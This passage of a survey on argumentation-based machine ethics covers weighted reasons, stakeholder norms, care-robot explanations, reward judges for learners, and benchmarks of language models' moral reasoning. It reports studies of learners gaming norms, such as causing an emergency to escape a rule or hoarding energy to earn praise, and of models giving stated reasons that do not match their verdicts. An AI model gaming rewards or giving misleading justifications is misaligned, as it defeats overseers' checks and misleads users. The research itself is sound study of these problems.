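| Café | Bystander | 25 | 0 | yes |
| Bystander | Café | 0 | 25 | no |
| Café | Save | 525 | 100 | yes |
| Save | Café | 100 | 25 | yes |
| Save | Bystander | 100 | 0 | yes |
| Bystander | Save | 500 | 100 | yes |

(In one place, Yu and colleagues give Café a justifying weight of 0 against Bystander, which does not change the result.)

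The only attack is from Café to Bystander, so saving the child and going to the café are both permissible, but standing by is not. The weights depend on which options we compare. Avoiding burns counts for 500 against Save, but for nothing between Café and Bystander, because you avoid burns either way. The child also dies either way, so only the promise counts between these two options, and it rules out standing by.

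With two kinds of weight, the rescue is heroic but optional, whereas with only one kind, Café would outweigh Save by 525 to 100 and rescuing the child would be wrong. The answer also depends on the rescuer. For a fireproof robot, we can remove the 500 for avoiding burns. Café then has a justifying weight of 25 and Bystander has 0, both below the 100 for saving the child, so the robot must go in.

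Yu and colleagues prove that at least one option is always permissible if two conditions hold. First, each option must have the same reasons, with the same weights, in every comparison with another option. Second, all the reasons must be of a suitable type, for example with equal justifying and requiring weight. "Café or Kid" does not meet the first condition but still has permissible options. Dilemmas can arise when reasons have more requiring than justifying weight. For example, if two options each rest on a duty with a requiring weight of 10 and no justifying weight, each attacks the other and neither is permissible.

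If several options are permissible, an agent still has to pick one. Yu and colleagues add a step that prefers the option whose justifying weight exceeds the other option's requiring weight by the larger margin. In their example, a judge has to award custody of a child. The child's stronger bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, while the better schools near the mother's home have weights of 6 and 2. Both options are permissible, but the father's margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so the judge awards custody to the father.

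They do not apply this step to the burning building. If they did, Café's margin over Save would be 525 − 100 = 425 and Save's margin over Café only 100 − 25 = 75, so an agent following the rule would go to the café and leave the child to die. The margin measures how easily someone can justify an option, not how good the option is. Most of Café's margin comes from the rescuer's own interest in avoiding burns, which excuses staying out but hardly makes it the better choice.

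As in the contractualist framework, the weights are based on facts that are taken as given, so the model does not distinguish a person who walks past the building without knowing that a child is inside from one who hears the screams. Yu and colleagues suggest studying how conclusions change with new information as future work.

### Who sets the priorities?

Liao and colleagues take the advisor's priority rules as given and note that their source depends on the field of application, but they do prevent one kind of abuse. Suppose a rule puts the manufacturer in charge during an emergency, and the manufacturer has a norm under which a minor fault counts as an emergency. If another stakeholder's argument defeats that classification, the manufacturer cannot use its emergency priority to restore it, because the advisor settles disputes about classification before it applies priorities between stakeholders.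 The advisor can also stop at the first level that has no dilemma, so that it ranks stakeholders only if the earlier levels leave one unresolved.

In a short summary of the work, Liao and colleagues give two reasons why designers do not settle all the conflicts before they sell the machine. Stakeholders can change during the machine's lifetime, and resolving conflicts as they arise makes it clear which stakeholder supported which decision. These are good reasons to keep the norms separate, but they do not determine who should write the priority rules.

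Stakeholders also lose control of the norms they supply. The smart speaker's manufacturer stated only that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and the advisor used this against the manufacturer's own wish to collect data. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu acknowledge this weakness in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*. They propose a "Dialogue Jiminy", in which each stakeholder's software representative makes claims, demands reasons, and concedes or retracts points. An explanation of the decision would list which representatives persuaded the others, and with which arguments. This would give stakeholders more say, though it might favour those with the best debating strategy.

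In the contractualist framework, the weights are supposed to express each person's own view, although Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually assign them or infer them from context. They acknowledge that people could change their weights to manipulate the result. If the partner in the cigarette example raised the weight for autonomy from 2 to 3, the two arguments would defeat each other and the robot would reach no verdict; at 4, the robot would tell. A designer could make manipulation harder by fixing one weight for everyone in the same position, such as the owner of a secret. That would arguably fit Scanlon's requirement of generic reasons better than personal weights, but it would ignore real differences in how much people mind.

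The question has a clearer answer in the custody case, because the law deliberately leaves the weighing to the judge, whereas a household robot has no comparable authority to choose weights for the family it serves. The judge must still examine all relevant aspects of the case and give reasons for the decision. Yu and colleagues describe their numbers as illustrative and present the model as a way to make such a justification transparent.

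### Do the numbers of people count?

The three methods also differ on whether the number of people on each side should affect the decision. Liao and colleagues reject majority rule. In their example, "the user" is a single stakeholder whether the speaker has one user or a whole family, and a conclusion gains no weight merely from having more arguments for it. In 2019, Liao and colleagues had mentioned taking the number and importance of stakeholders into account, but left this for later.

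By design, the contractualist framework does not add together different people's reasons. Suppose the partner and two adult children all want to know about the cigarette, each with an autonomy reason of weight 2. Their combined weight would be 6, but the smoker's reason, with weight 3, still beats each of theirs separately, so the robot keeps the secret. This protects one person with a serious objection from many people with minor ones. It is harder to accept when the stakes are equal. If a robot can save either one person or five, and each of the six has an equally strong reason to want rescue, the arguments for the two actions defeat each other and the framework gives no verdict, though most people would want the robot to save the five.

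Balancing does add up weights. Suppose more children are trapped in the burning building, and each child adds 100 to both weights of Save. With five children, going to the café is still permissible because its weight of 525 exceeds Save's requiring weight of 500. With six, Save's requiring weight rises to 600, so rescue becomes compulsory despite the burns.

But adding up reasons can let many trivial ones justify leaving someone to die. Suppose a fireproof robot could either save one child from a fire or do small favours for a hundred people, and each favour has a justifying weight of 1. The favours total 100, which equals the requiring weight of saving the child, so the robot is permitted to leave the child in the fire. A compromise would add up the reasons that belong to one person but not those of different people. The balancing model cannot do this yet because it does not record which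 person each reason belongs to, and Yu and colleagues leave a version with several agents to future work.

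## What systems have been built, and what did their tests show?

Most frameworks in this field are presented with definitions and a small example, but far fewer have been tested. For *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner searched three databases and two specialist workshops for work on value-based reasoning. They selected 57 articles from 399 search results, 16 of them from a single workshop in 2023. The most common problem was complexity, because comparing many values across many possible futures may take too long for a system that has to act in real time. The next most common was generalisability. Researchers often left claims about a framework's usefulness to future work, partly because they lacked realistic scenarios and data. Morgan and Wyner ask for realistic dilemmas that researchers could use to compare their methods.

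The existing tests support different kinds of conclusions. A worked example shows that the definitions give the intended answer in one case, usually one the designers chose. A simulation shows that a program runs and that a learner responds to it. Only studies of people can show whether anyone understands the arguments or decides better because of them.

### A care robot that explains itself

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz built a robot, both in simulation and physically, that looks after an elderly person. It decides what to do in three steps:

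1. Sensors and other inputs answer ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the battery is low and whether the patient has refused medicine.
2. A decision tree turns the answers into scores. For each of six actions, it estimates how far the action satisfies or violates each of seven duties, from 2 (satisfies it a lot) to −2 (violates it a lot).
3. A principle compares the actions in pairs and sorts them.

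A learning program derived the principle from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions, in cases where the ethicists agreed. It searched for thresholds that reproduced those judgements and produced ten clauses. One action is preferable to another if the differences between their scores meet all the thresholds in at least one clause. The principle matches every training case, but this does not test it, because the program adjusts the thresholds until they fit those cases.

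The robot could not explain its choices. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, therefore restated them as arguments. In their example, the robot has reminded the patient to take medicine, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. Four actions satisfy at least one duty:

| Action | Staying ready | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
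|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning the patient means telling them that the robot will notify an overseer if they keep refusing. Each of the four actions has an argument for it, and each preference between two actions gives an argument against the less preferable one. Warning beats charging under a clause that requires an advantage of at least 1 in preventing harm and allows large losses of readiness and autonomy. Warning beats notifying because the two differ only in autonomy, which warning respects more. No action beats warning, so the only extension recommends it.

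If someone asks why the robot did not charge its battery, the robot can now cite the argument for warning, the scores and the clause. It cannot explain why preventing harm has this priority, because Liao and colleagues have not yet connected the clauses to the cases behind them.

Liao and colleagues also offer a proof that the arguments match the robot's choices, meaning that some extension accepts an action exactly when the action can come first in a sorted list. The proof assumes that the first action in the list beats every later one, which the principle does not guarantee. Suppose three actions have the same scores except for readiness, where they score 0, 1 and 2. Under one clause, a one-point shortfall in readiness does not matter, so the action with 0 counts as at least as good as the one with 1, and the one with 1 as at least as good as the one with 2. The robot could therefore put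 the least ready action first. But a two-point shortfall does matter when nothing else differs, so the most ready action beats the least ready one, and no extension accepts the least ready one.

A separate framework handles conflicting perceptions. Suppose the robot's inputs indicate that the battery is both low and full, and also that it is faulty. The argument from "full" against "low" assumes a normal battery, so the fault defeats it, and the robot concludes that the battery is low. Charging now scores 2 for readiness, though warning still wins. (Liao and colleagues state that the comparisons between actions stay the same. By their own thresholds, charging now also beats looking for a task, which already beat charging.)

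The robot thus corrects its beliefs about the world before it compares duties, but it cannot represent that it has failed to check something.

### Judges that set a learner's reward

A reinforcement learning program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to prefer actions that bring higher rewards. Someone has to write the rule that calculates the reward. *AJAR* (Alcaraz, Boissier, Chaput and Leturc, 2023) introduced a system of the same name that uses an argumentation framework as this rule. A chapter of Rémy Chaput's thesis, *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, describes the system and its experiments in detail.

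The experiments simulate a local electricity network in which households, offices and a school learn when to consume, store, buy and share energy. There are four judges, one each for affordability, security of supply, environmental sustainability and inclusiveness, which means that everyone enjoys similar comfort. Every judge has its own graph of arguments for and against the claim that an action respected its value. After each action:

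1. The judge removes the arguments that do not apply. If a learner consumed 27% more than the average, the arguments "more than 10% above average" and "more than 20% above average" stay, but "more than 30% above average" goes.
2. It computes the grounded extension of what remains.
3. It turns the numbers of surviving arguments for and against into a reward.
4. The system combines the four judges' rewards into one.

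A designer can use attacks between arguments to close loopholes. For example, a learner might hoard energy in one step so that it can earn praise for giving it away in the next. The designer can then add the argument "it hoarded energy in the previous step", which attacks the argument for praising the gift.

Chaput compares five formulas for the third step. Here are three of them, where *p* and *c* are the numbers of surviving arguments for and against, and *P* and *C* are the numbers in the whole graph:

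```
simple:   p / (p + c),  or 0.5 if no argument survives
grad:     0.5 + 0.5 × p/P − 0.5 × c/C
offset:   the smaller of 1 and (1 + p) / (1 + c)
```

For a graph with four arguments on each side, they give these rewards:

| Surviving arguments | simple | grad | offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for, 0 against | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 for, 0 against | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 2 for, 2 against | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
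| 0 for, 3 against | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The simulations had 26 or 101 learners. In some, all four judges were active throughout, while in others a new judge joined every 2,000 steps, or one left. With ten runs of each scenario, every combination of formulas reached a score above 0.9, and "simple", "grad" and "offset" did slightly better than the other two.

The score is the average reward at the end of a run, so it shows that programs can learn from rewards of this kind, even when the set of values changes during training. It does not show that the learners behaved well by any other measure, because a fault in a judge's graph could raise the score as easily as good behaviour. A score of 0.9 is also less impressive under some formulas than others. As the table shows, "offset" gives full marks to an action with as many arguments against it as for it, and even to one that no argument mentions.

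Chaput presents the work as a proof of concept and did not compare the learners with standard algorithms. He tested an earlier version in which judges use logical rules instead of arguments. It scored nearly 1 for affordability and security of supply, but about 0.5 for inclusiveness. The two versions calculate rewards differently, so these figures do not show that arguments work better than rules.

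The system can combine the judges' rewards by taking the average or the lowest. Taking the lowest makes the learner work on the value it satisfies least, but if a badly designed graph never gives more than 0.2, the learner gets no useful feedback about the other values. Chaput's alternative picks one reward at random, with lower rewards more likely to be picked. If the judges give 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, it picks 0.1 three times out of four.

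All these methods hide dilemmas from the learner. When rewards are averaged, two judges who give 1 and 0 produce the same reward as two who both give 0.5. In a VAF, an argument about affordability could attack one about sustainability, but AJAR does not represent this conflict because it keeps each value in a separate graph. Chaput recognises the problem and suggests sending each judge's reward to the learner separately.

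AJAR's judges also have data on the whole network, while each learner observes only part of it. A judge can therefore lower a household's reward for consuming more than average even if the household could not have known the average. The earlier version, which uses logical rules, judges each learner by what it observed. In the terms used for the three care robots, AJAR enforces an objective duty, and the rule-based version comes closer to enforcing a subjective one.

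### Learners that get round a norm

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines AJAR with the Jiminy advisor in a system called π-NoCCHIO. Stakeholders supply norms such as "do not speed", along with reasons why a norm might not apply and reasons why it might apply after all. An argumentation framework determines whether each norm is in force in the current situation, and the learner tries to complete its task while giving priority to compliance. Alcaraz tests the system in four versions of a simulated taxi world and tracks the reward and the number of violations during training.

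Writing the arguments by hand is slow, so the dissertation adds an algorithm that extracts them from data. It treats each property of a case as a possible argument and divides continuous measurements into six intervals. Alcaraz compares the algorithm's accuracy on several datasets with that of a support vector machine, a standard classifier. This comparison can show whether a readable graph predicts the labels in the data as well as an opaque model does, but not whether the labels are morally right.

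The dissertation also identifies a problem for any learner that must obey norms with exceptions. Alcaraz calls it norm avoidance. For example, if vehicles may enter the park only in an emergency, a vehicle rewarded for crossing it could learn to cause an emergency. It would then enter without violating the norm, so counting violations would not reveal the problem.

Alcaraz's tests of possible remedies vary three conditions: whether the learner or something else makes the norm inapplicable, whether a fully compliant route to the goal exists, and whether the learner has a second goal that would make the norm inapplicable anyway. The last condition resembles the doctrine of double effect. Two learners may bring about the same exception, one to escape the norm and the other as a side effect of a legitimate task, and only their intentions distinguish them, as with the two self-driving cars that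 hit the dog.

### A patient who refuses medicine

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, by Paolo Baldi and colleagues, also considers a patient who refuses medicine, but leaves the decision to a human. The program uses answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver lists every set of statements that satisfies them. It contains two principles, beneficence and respect for autonomy, and two facts, the risk to the patient and the patient's refusal:

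```
risk, beneficence            →  give the medicine
refusal, autonomy            →  do not give it
give the medicine, refusal   →  autonomy does not hold
do not give it, risk         →  beneficence does not hold
```

Each principle leads to an argument against the other, so there are two stable extensions, one for giving the medicine and one for withholding it. Baldi and colleagues give weights to facts but not to principles, and a chain of reasoning takes the lowest weight among its facts. In their example, the risk has weight 7 and the refusal has weight 9, so giving the medicine weighs 7 and withholding it weighs 9, which slightly favours withholding it.

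A user can also set a budget for inconsistency and ignore attacks up to that weight. Both attacks here weigh 7, because each depends on both facts. With a budget of 7, the program returns a third extension in which both principles hold. This extension supports both giving the medicine and withholding it, which shows the user how strong a conflict they would have to overlook.

The recommendation is sensitive to the assumed risk. The patient has a severe illness (9 out of 10) and reduced mental capacity (8 out of 10). Baldi and colleagues assume a risk of 70% in the weighted example, but their description of the risk system gives a patient with these scores a risk of 95%. At 95%, giving the medicine would outweigh withholding it by 9.5 to 9, and the recommendation would reverse.

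It is also unclear what it means for a refusal of 9 to outweigh a risk of 7, since one number measures reluctance and the other danger. The principles have no weights of their own, but comparing the two facts in effect ranks the principles. In this model, reduced mental capacity raises the risk but does not weaken the refusal, although a doctor would usually ask whether the patient is capable of refusing. The code is public, so others can change the rules. Baldi and colleagues report no experiment and have not yet proved that the program computes what their definitions require.

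### A sprinkler in the rain

A fixed ranking of values may not suit every situation. *CAVA*, by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, lets the values, their ranking and the expected results of actions change with the context. Its example is a garden sprinkler with two values, keeping the garden watered and conserving water. Each option, on or off, gives one argument per value, so there are four arguments.

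By default, watering ranks above conservation, so the only argument that survives is "turn the sprinkler on, because this waters the garden". When the context is rain, the garden gets watered even if the sprinkler is off, and watering no longer ranks above conservation. Leaving the sprinkler off then serves both values, so the system recommends it.

Rain has to change the ranking as well as the facts. If it changed only the facts, "turn it on, because this waters the garden" would still defeat "leave it off, because this saves water", since watering would still rank higher. Both options would leave the garden watered, so they would tie on watering, and the system would treat them as equally acceptable. Most people who rank watering first would still save water when the garden was already wet. The modeller has to anticipate this case and write it into the context.

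CAVA also defines acceptance more narrowly than Dung does. To be accepted, an argument must itself attack every argument that attacks it, so one argument cannot defend another. In the newspaper example, proof that the letter was a forgery could not make the spokesman's statement acceptable again.

McKinlay and colleagues leave a software implementation to future work, so their sprinkler example has only been worked out on paper. A context becomes active when its conditions are true, whether or not the agent knows this. A sprinkler with a broken rain sensor would therefore need an additional model of what it has detected.

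### Does any system represent both knowledge and duty?

| System | Knowledge | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-driven care robot | resolves conflicting perceptions | scores for seven duties | worked example and proof |
| AJAR | judges use the full state of the network | none, only values | simulation |
| π-NoCCHIO | uses facts about the current state | explicit norms with exceptions | simulations and datasets |
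| Weighted assumption-based argumentation | gives weights to facts | principles that can give way | worked example with public code |
| CAVA | uses facts to select a context | none, only values | worked example |

All five systems use information about the world, but none has an operator for "the agent knows that". A designer could add a perception for "the tablets are vital" to the value-driven robot, and an action, "check the database", with its own scores. But nothing in the framework would connect that action with what the robot does not know.

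The most expressive frameworks do not have the most experimental evidence. Bringsjord and colleagues' adjudicator has operators for both knowledge and obligation, as does Leturc and Bonnet's logic, but Leturc and Bonnet's published transport example illustrates the logic rather than testing it. AJAR's learners have been through many simulated runs, but its judges cannot represent that a household did not know something.

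### Citizens, courts and users

PARMENIDES is a tool for public consultation. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain that it presents a government policy as an argument with stated circumstances, goals and values, then takes the user through critical questions about each part. It records whether each person disputes the facts or the values, whereas an ordinary petition against speed cameras would show only that the people who signed it were opposed.

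Its successor, the Structured Consultation Tool, also lets users propose their own policies, which the program criticises automatically. Both tools leave out critical questions about the underlying model, such as whether an action is possible. A citizen who thinks the government has overlooked an option can therefore say so only by making a proposal in the later tool. In their account of the two tools, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe the design but do not report how well citizens understood the questions or whether any government changed a policy as a result.

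Bench-Capon used a model with some two dozen arguments to try to reproduce the verdicts of real courts in seven disputes about the ownership of animals. In *Ghen v Rich*, a whaler harpooned a whale that later washed ashore, where someone else found it and sold it. The whaler won because the court respected an established custom of the whaling industry. In the model, the argument from custom defeats the argument that courts should not regulate competition, which had decided the earlier case about the fisherman and his net. The model fits the verdicts, but Bench-Capon knew them in advance, so predicting unseen decisions would be a stronger test.

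The same caution applies to explanations of experiments in economics. In the Dictator Game, one player receives money and may give any part of it to another. Someone who cared only about money would give nothing, but in a study by Forsythe and colleagues in which players had $10, 79% gave something and 20% gave half. Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss value-based reasoning as an explanation, since players may care about more than money. The results do show that a model with wealth as its only value is too simple. But a modeller who can choose the other values and their ranking afterwards could also have explained many other results. A VAF makes more specific predictions about which arguments people should accept, and Bodanza and Freidin have compared such predictions with people's judgements of argument strength in an experiment.

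Baldi and colleagues describe two systems that advise professionals, MedEthEx for medical ethics and EthEl for eldercare, both by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. Like the value-driven robot, these systems learned rules from ethicists' judgements about training cases. Agreement with ethicists is useful evidence about the rules, but it does not show whether a nurse who consults the system makes better decisions. In none of the evaluations described here did clinicians or carers use a system to make a real decision.

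The case for argument-based explanations relies partly on research about other software. Liao and colleagues cite a 1995 study of expert systems, which found that justifications changed users' attitudes more than other kinds of explanation did. But a persuasive justification can also lead people to trust bad advice. A study would have to include some wrong recommendations to test whether users can detect them.

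In his thesis, Chaput suggests that lay users may find AJAR's graphs easier to read than logical rules, but acknowledges that he had not tested this. *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, January 2026) presents a project to test it. The project uses a simulated garden in which gardeners earn money by selling flowers but must also limit pollution and protect biodiversity. The researchers planned to design the argument graphs in 2026 and, in 2027, to explain the rewards through a dialogue and develop an experiment on whether lay people understand AJAR's ethical judgements.

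## Can language models supply the arguments or do without the framework?

In most of the systems described so far, a person has to write the arguments or the rules that generate them. Large language models can now write fluent arguments on almost any moral question, which few people expected. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, recall the earlier belief that machines would need either a moral theory written in a symbolic programming language or some way to learn values from human choices. But training on internet text and human feedback was enough for at least some moral reasoning.

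A modeller could therefore use a language model to supply the framework's arguments, or drop the framework and ask the model directly. The choice depends on how well models find moral reasons and whether the reasons they give match their verdicts. Results on both go out of date quickly, so each score below applies only to the models named with it.

### Finding the moral considerations

*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) divides moral advice into two steps. The adviser first turns an abstract value into a precept for the situation, then checks whether the consequences of each action satisfy that precept. In one of its cases, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor's help to die. The value of sanctity gives the precept "uphold the sanctity of life", and helping the patient die contradicts it.

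Galatolo and colleagues' benchmark, AMAeval, covers 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Phi 3 and 4, and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model grades existing pieces of reasoning and also writes its own, which a trained classifier marks as good or bad. The classifier accepted 97% of the applications of a precept written by Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model overall, but only 70% of its derivations from a value. The same gap appeared in 17 of the 18 models. The exact figures are uncertain because the classifier matched human labels on only 75% of its test items, but the pattern is plausible, since a value such as loyalty does not determine what to do in a given case. Modellers have so far worked that out by hand. The benchmark leaves out closed models and reasoning models, so its scores don't show how well today's best systems would do.

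Zhu and Lazar tested newer models and defend them against critics. One of the most ambitious critical studies, MoReBench, scores free-form answers to dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers, and strong models typically scored between 60% and 75%. Zhu and Lazar instead gave the models the philosophers' own task of writing a checklist. On 100 dilemmas, the results were:

| Model | Score of its free-form answers (%) | Philosophers' points covered by its checklists (%) |
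|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

They also blame the checklists because, by their count, 44% of the philosophers' 11,450 criteria broke the benchmark's rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1 and V3.2, three Gemini models, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2 Pro, two Qwen 3.5 models and the small Gemma 3 4B.

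This makes the original low scores weak evidence against the models. The new scores are not strong evidence for them, because Gemma 3 4B scores 89.0 after the rewrite, almost the same as GPT-5.4 at 89.9. Either a very small model reasons about ethics almost as well as a much larger one, or the criteria are now so general that any sensible answer meets them. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas, and leave open whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

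Coverage matters most to someone building a framework, because one missing counterargument can change which arguments are accepted. The results on coverage are encouraging. Across 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the model's checklist and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosopher's. However, nearly half of the models' extra points concerned framing and practical wisdom, and the philosophers did slightly better on consequences.

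### Do the stated reasons match the decision?

In an argumentation framework, the surviving arguments determine the verdict, so they also explain it. A language model can give reasons that have little to do with its verdict.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in more than 600 responses to six classic dilemmas. The responses came from 13 models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Ministral 8B and four Qwen3 models. Other language models sorted the responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to universal principles. They placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, where about 20% of people fall.

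The stage of the stated reasons was fairly strongly associated with the chosen action (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, above all GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of a lower stage. They suggest that training teaches models to sound morally mature, which they call "moral ventriloquism". The evidence for a mismatch is weaker than it seems, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not actions. A person at any stage can defend stealing a drug for a dying wife, or refusing to steal it. A better test would be to remove a reason from the case and see whether the verdict changes. This is easy in an argumentation framework, where one can delete an argument and recalculate.

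Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, cross-examined nine models on 200 ambiguous dilemmas: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning before it from the justification after it.
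2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the argument scheme in each text and adapts that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judge whether the defence is acceptable, relevant and sufficient. People settle disagreements about failures.

Of all the defences, 18% failed in at least one respect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 55% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 51%, while the other seven models ranged from 1% to 13%. Claude judged its own defences, but GPT-5.4 marked them insufficient about as often. In most failures the model hedged or narrowed its claim under questioning, and only 2% of all defences contradicted or abandoned the original position. It is debatable whether hedging or narrowing a claim should count as failure. If a model recommends respecting a patient's refusal and then admits that the answer would differ for a confused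 patient, it has named an exception, which formal argumentation treats as a normal part of reasoning. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one.

Their results also matter for extracting arguments from a model's text. About 70% of the texts used value-based practical reasoning, which Atkinson's scheme describes, so much of the material already has a suitable form. But for every model with readable reasoning, the justification used a different scheme from the reasoning in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning texts to 16% of the justifications. Some of this difference may be noise, since a single model assigned all the schemes. If the shift is real, an argument graph built from the justification would give consequences more prominence than they had when the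 model was deciding. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for GPT-5.4, because they receive its reasoning only in encrypted form.

### Decisive but pliable

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried to improve the moral judgement of a small model, Gemma-4 4B, by training it to argue better. They took dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, and a larger Gemma model wrote each one as a premise *P* and two duties, *D*₁ and *D*₂. A logic solver confirmed that in 156 of the 185 candidates, *P* is consistent with each duty but not with both together. The small model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared every pair in both orders. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward.

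| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The trained model was firmer and more consistent, but no better at questioning what a user told it and slightly worse at interpreting fables. The last two changes are small and come from one training run of one small model, although two variants of the training produced the same overall pattern. A developer who checked only for consistency could wrongly conclude that the model's judgement had improved.

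The solver could confirm that two duties conflict, but its encoding could not express that one outweighs the other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point to Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks as an example of the orderings the encoding lacks. The judge was also the model being trained, so its standards shifted during training. A reward calculated from a graph of arguments, as in AJAR, at least stays fixed and can be inspected.

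### One pipeline and its errors

These weaknesses suggest a division of labour in which the language model extracts facts, values and candidate arguments from ordinary text, and the framework calculates which arguments are acceptable and shows why. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, divide such pipelines into four stages. The care-robot case can illustrate these stages, though the example and its numbers are not from that paper. Suppose the question is whether the robot should tell the nurse about the missed heart tablets.

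1. *Construction.* The model writes an argument for telling her, that she could prevent a collapse, and one against, that the robot promised confidentiality.
2. *Assessment.* The model rates the strength of each argument from 0 to 1, here 0.8 for the danger and 0.6 for the promise. The claim "the robot should tell her" starts at 0.5.
3. *Calculation.* A fixed formula combines the strengths.
4. *Decision.* The answer is yes if the claim ends at 0.5 or more.

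One of the formulas that Han and colleagues use works as follows. Let *S* be the combined strength of the supporting arguments, *A* that of the attacking arguments and *b* the claim's starting value:

```
S      =  1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)...      and likewise for A
final  =  b + (1 − b)(S − A)            if S ≥ A
final  =  b − b(A − S)                  if S < A
```

With the numbers above, the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the robot tells the nurse. Small changes to the model's contribution can reverse this:

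| What the model supplies | Final strength | Tell the nurse? |
|---|---|---|
| Danger 0.8, promise 0.6 | 0.60 | yes |
| Danger 0.8, promise 0.9 | 0.45 | no |
| The same, with the danger argument repeated in other words | 0.53 | yes |
| Danger 0.8, promise 0.9, claim starts at the model's own estimate of 0.7 | 0.63 | yes |

The calculation is correct in every row. The errors occur earlier, when the model misjudges a strength, writes one argument twice, leaves one out or invents a fact. The starting value can also let the model's first guess determine the result. In Han and colleagues' debate experiments, accuracy fell when they replaced the model's estimate with a neutral 0.5.

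A value-based framework ranks values instead of using these strengths, but the model then has to label each argument with a value. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) prompts for the single core value behind each option in a dilemma. In an example from *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), GPT-4o extracts four values from one short argument about a friend who eats your food without asking, including "respect for personal space" and "respect for boundaries". Whether these count as one value or two can change the outcome, as it did when Hal's life and Carla's life became separate values.

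People also leave premises unstated. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes a system in which a language model supplies the missing steps and other programs translate them into logic. The system prompts the model for one chain of reasoning that leads to the speaker's claim and another that leads to a neutral or opposite one. Since a model can produce both on request, the premises it supplies are guesses at what the speaker had in mind, and someone should check them with the speaker where possible.

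Adding argumentation does not always improve results. Han and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write arguments and a second model, Perplexity Decider, to score them. On six sets of debates and discussions, DeepSeek alone was correct 74.4% of the time, and an earlier argumentation method, ArgLLM, about 65%. Their method, which writes arguments from each speaker's point of view, reached 78.4%, but that was only 1.4 points more than Perplexity Decider alone, at 77.0%. The task was mostly to predict outcomes such as who won, rather than to work out who was right.

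For fact-checking, Han and colleagues let more credible evidence attack less credible evidence that contradicts it, and calculate the grounded extension. A language model receives the result and writes the answer. Filtering by the grounded extension beat ordinary use of the retrieved evidence in all six settings. However, a model that writes the final answer can produce one that doesn't follow from the calculation, in which case the graph no longer explains the answer.

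The gains can be much larger when a problem has exact rules. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models write logic programs, a solver runs them, and the models use its feedback to correct their code. On tests that include logic puzzles and Sudoku, this method averaged 78.0% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for the models alone. *DeonticBench* (2026) cites similar work in which a solver improved reasoning about statutes. Solver feedback can reveal that a program does not run or contradicts itself, but not that a working rule misstates the robot's obligations to its patient.

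### Reasoning together

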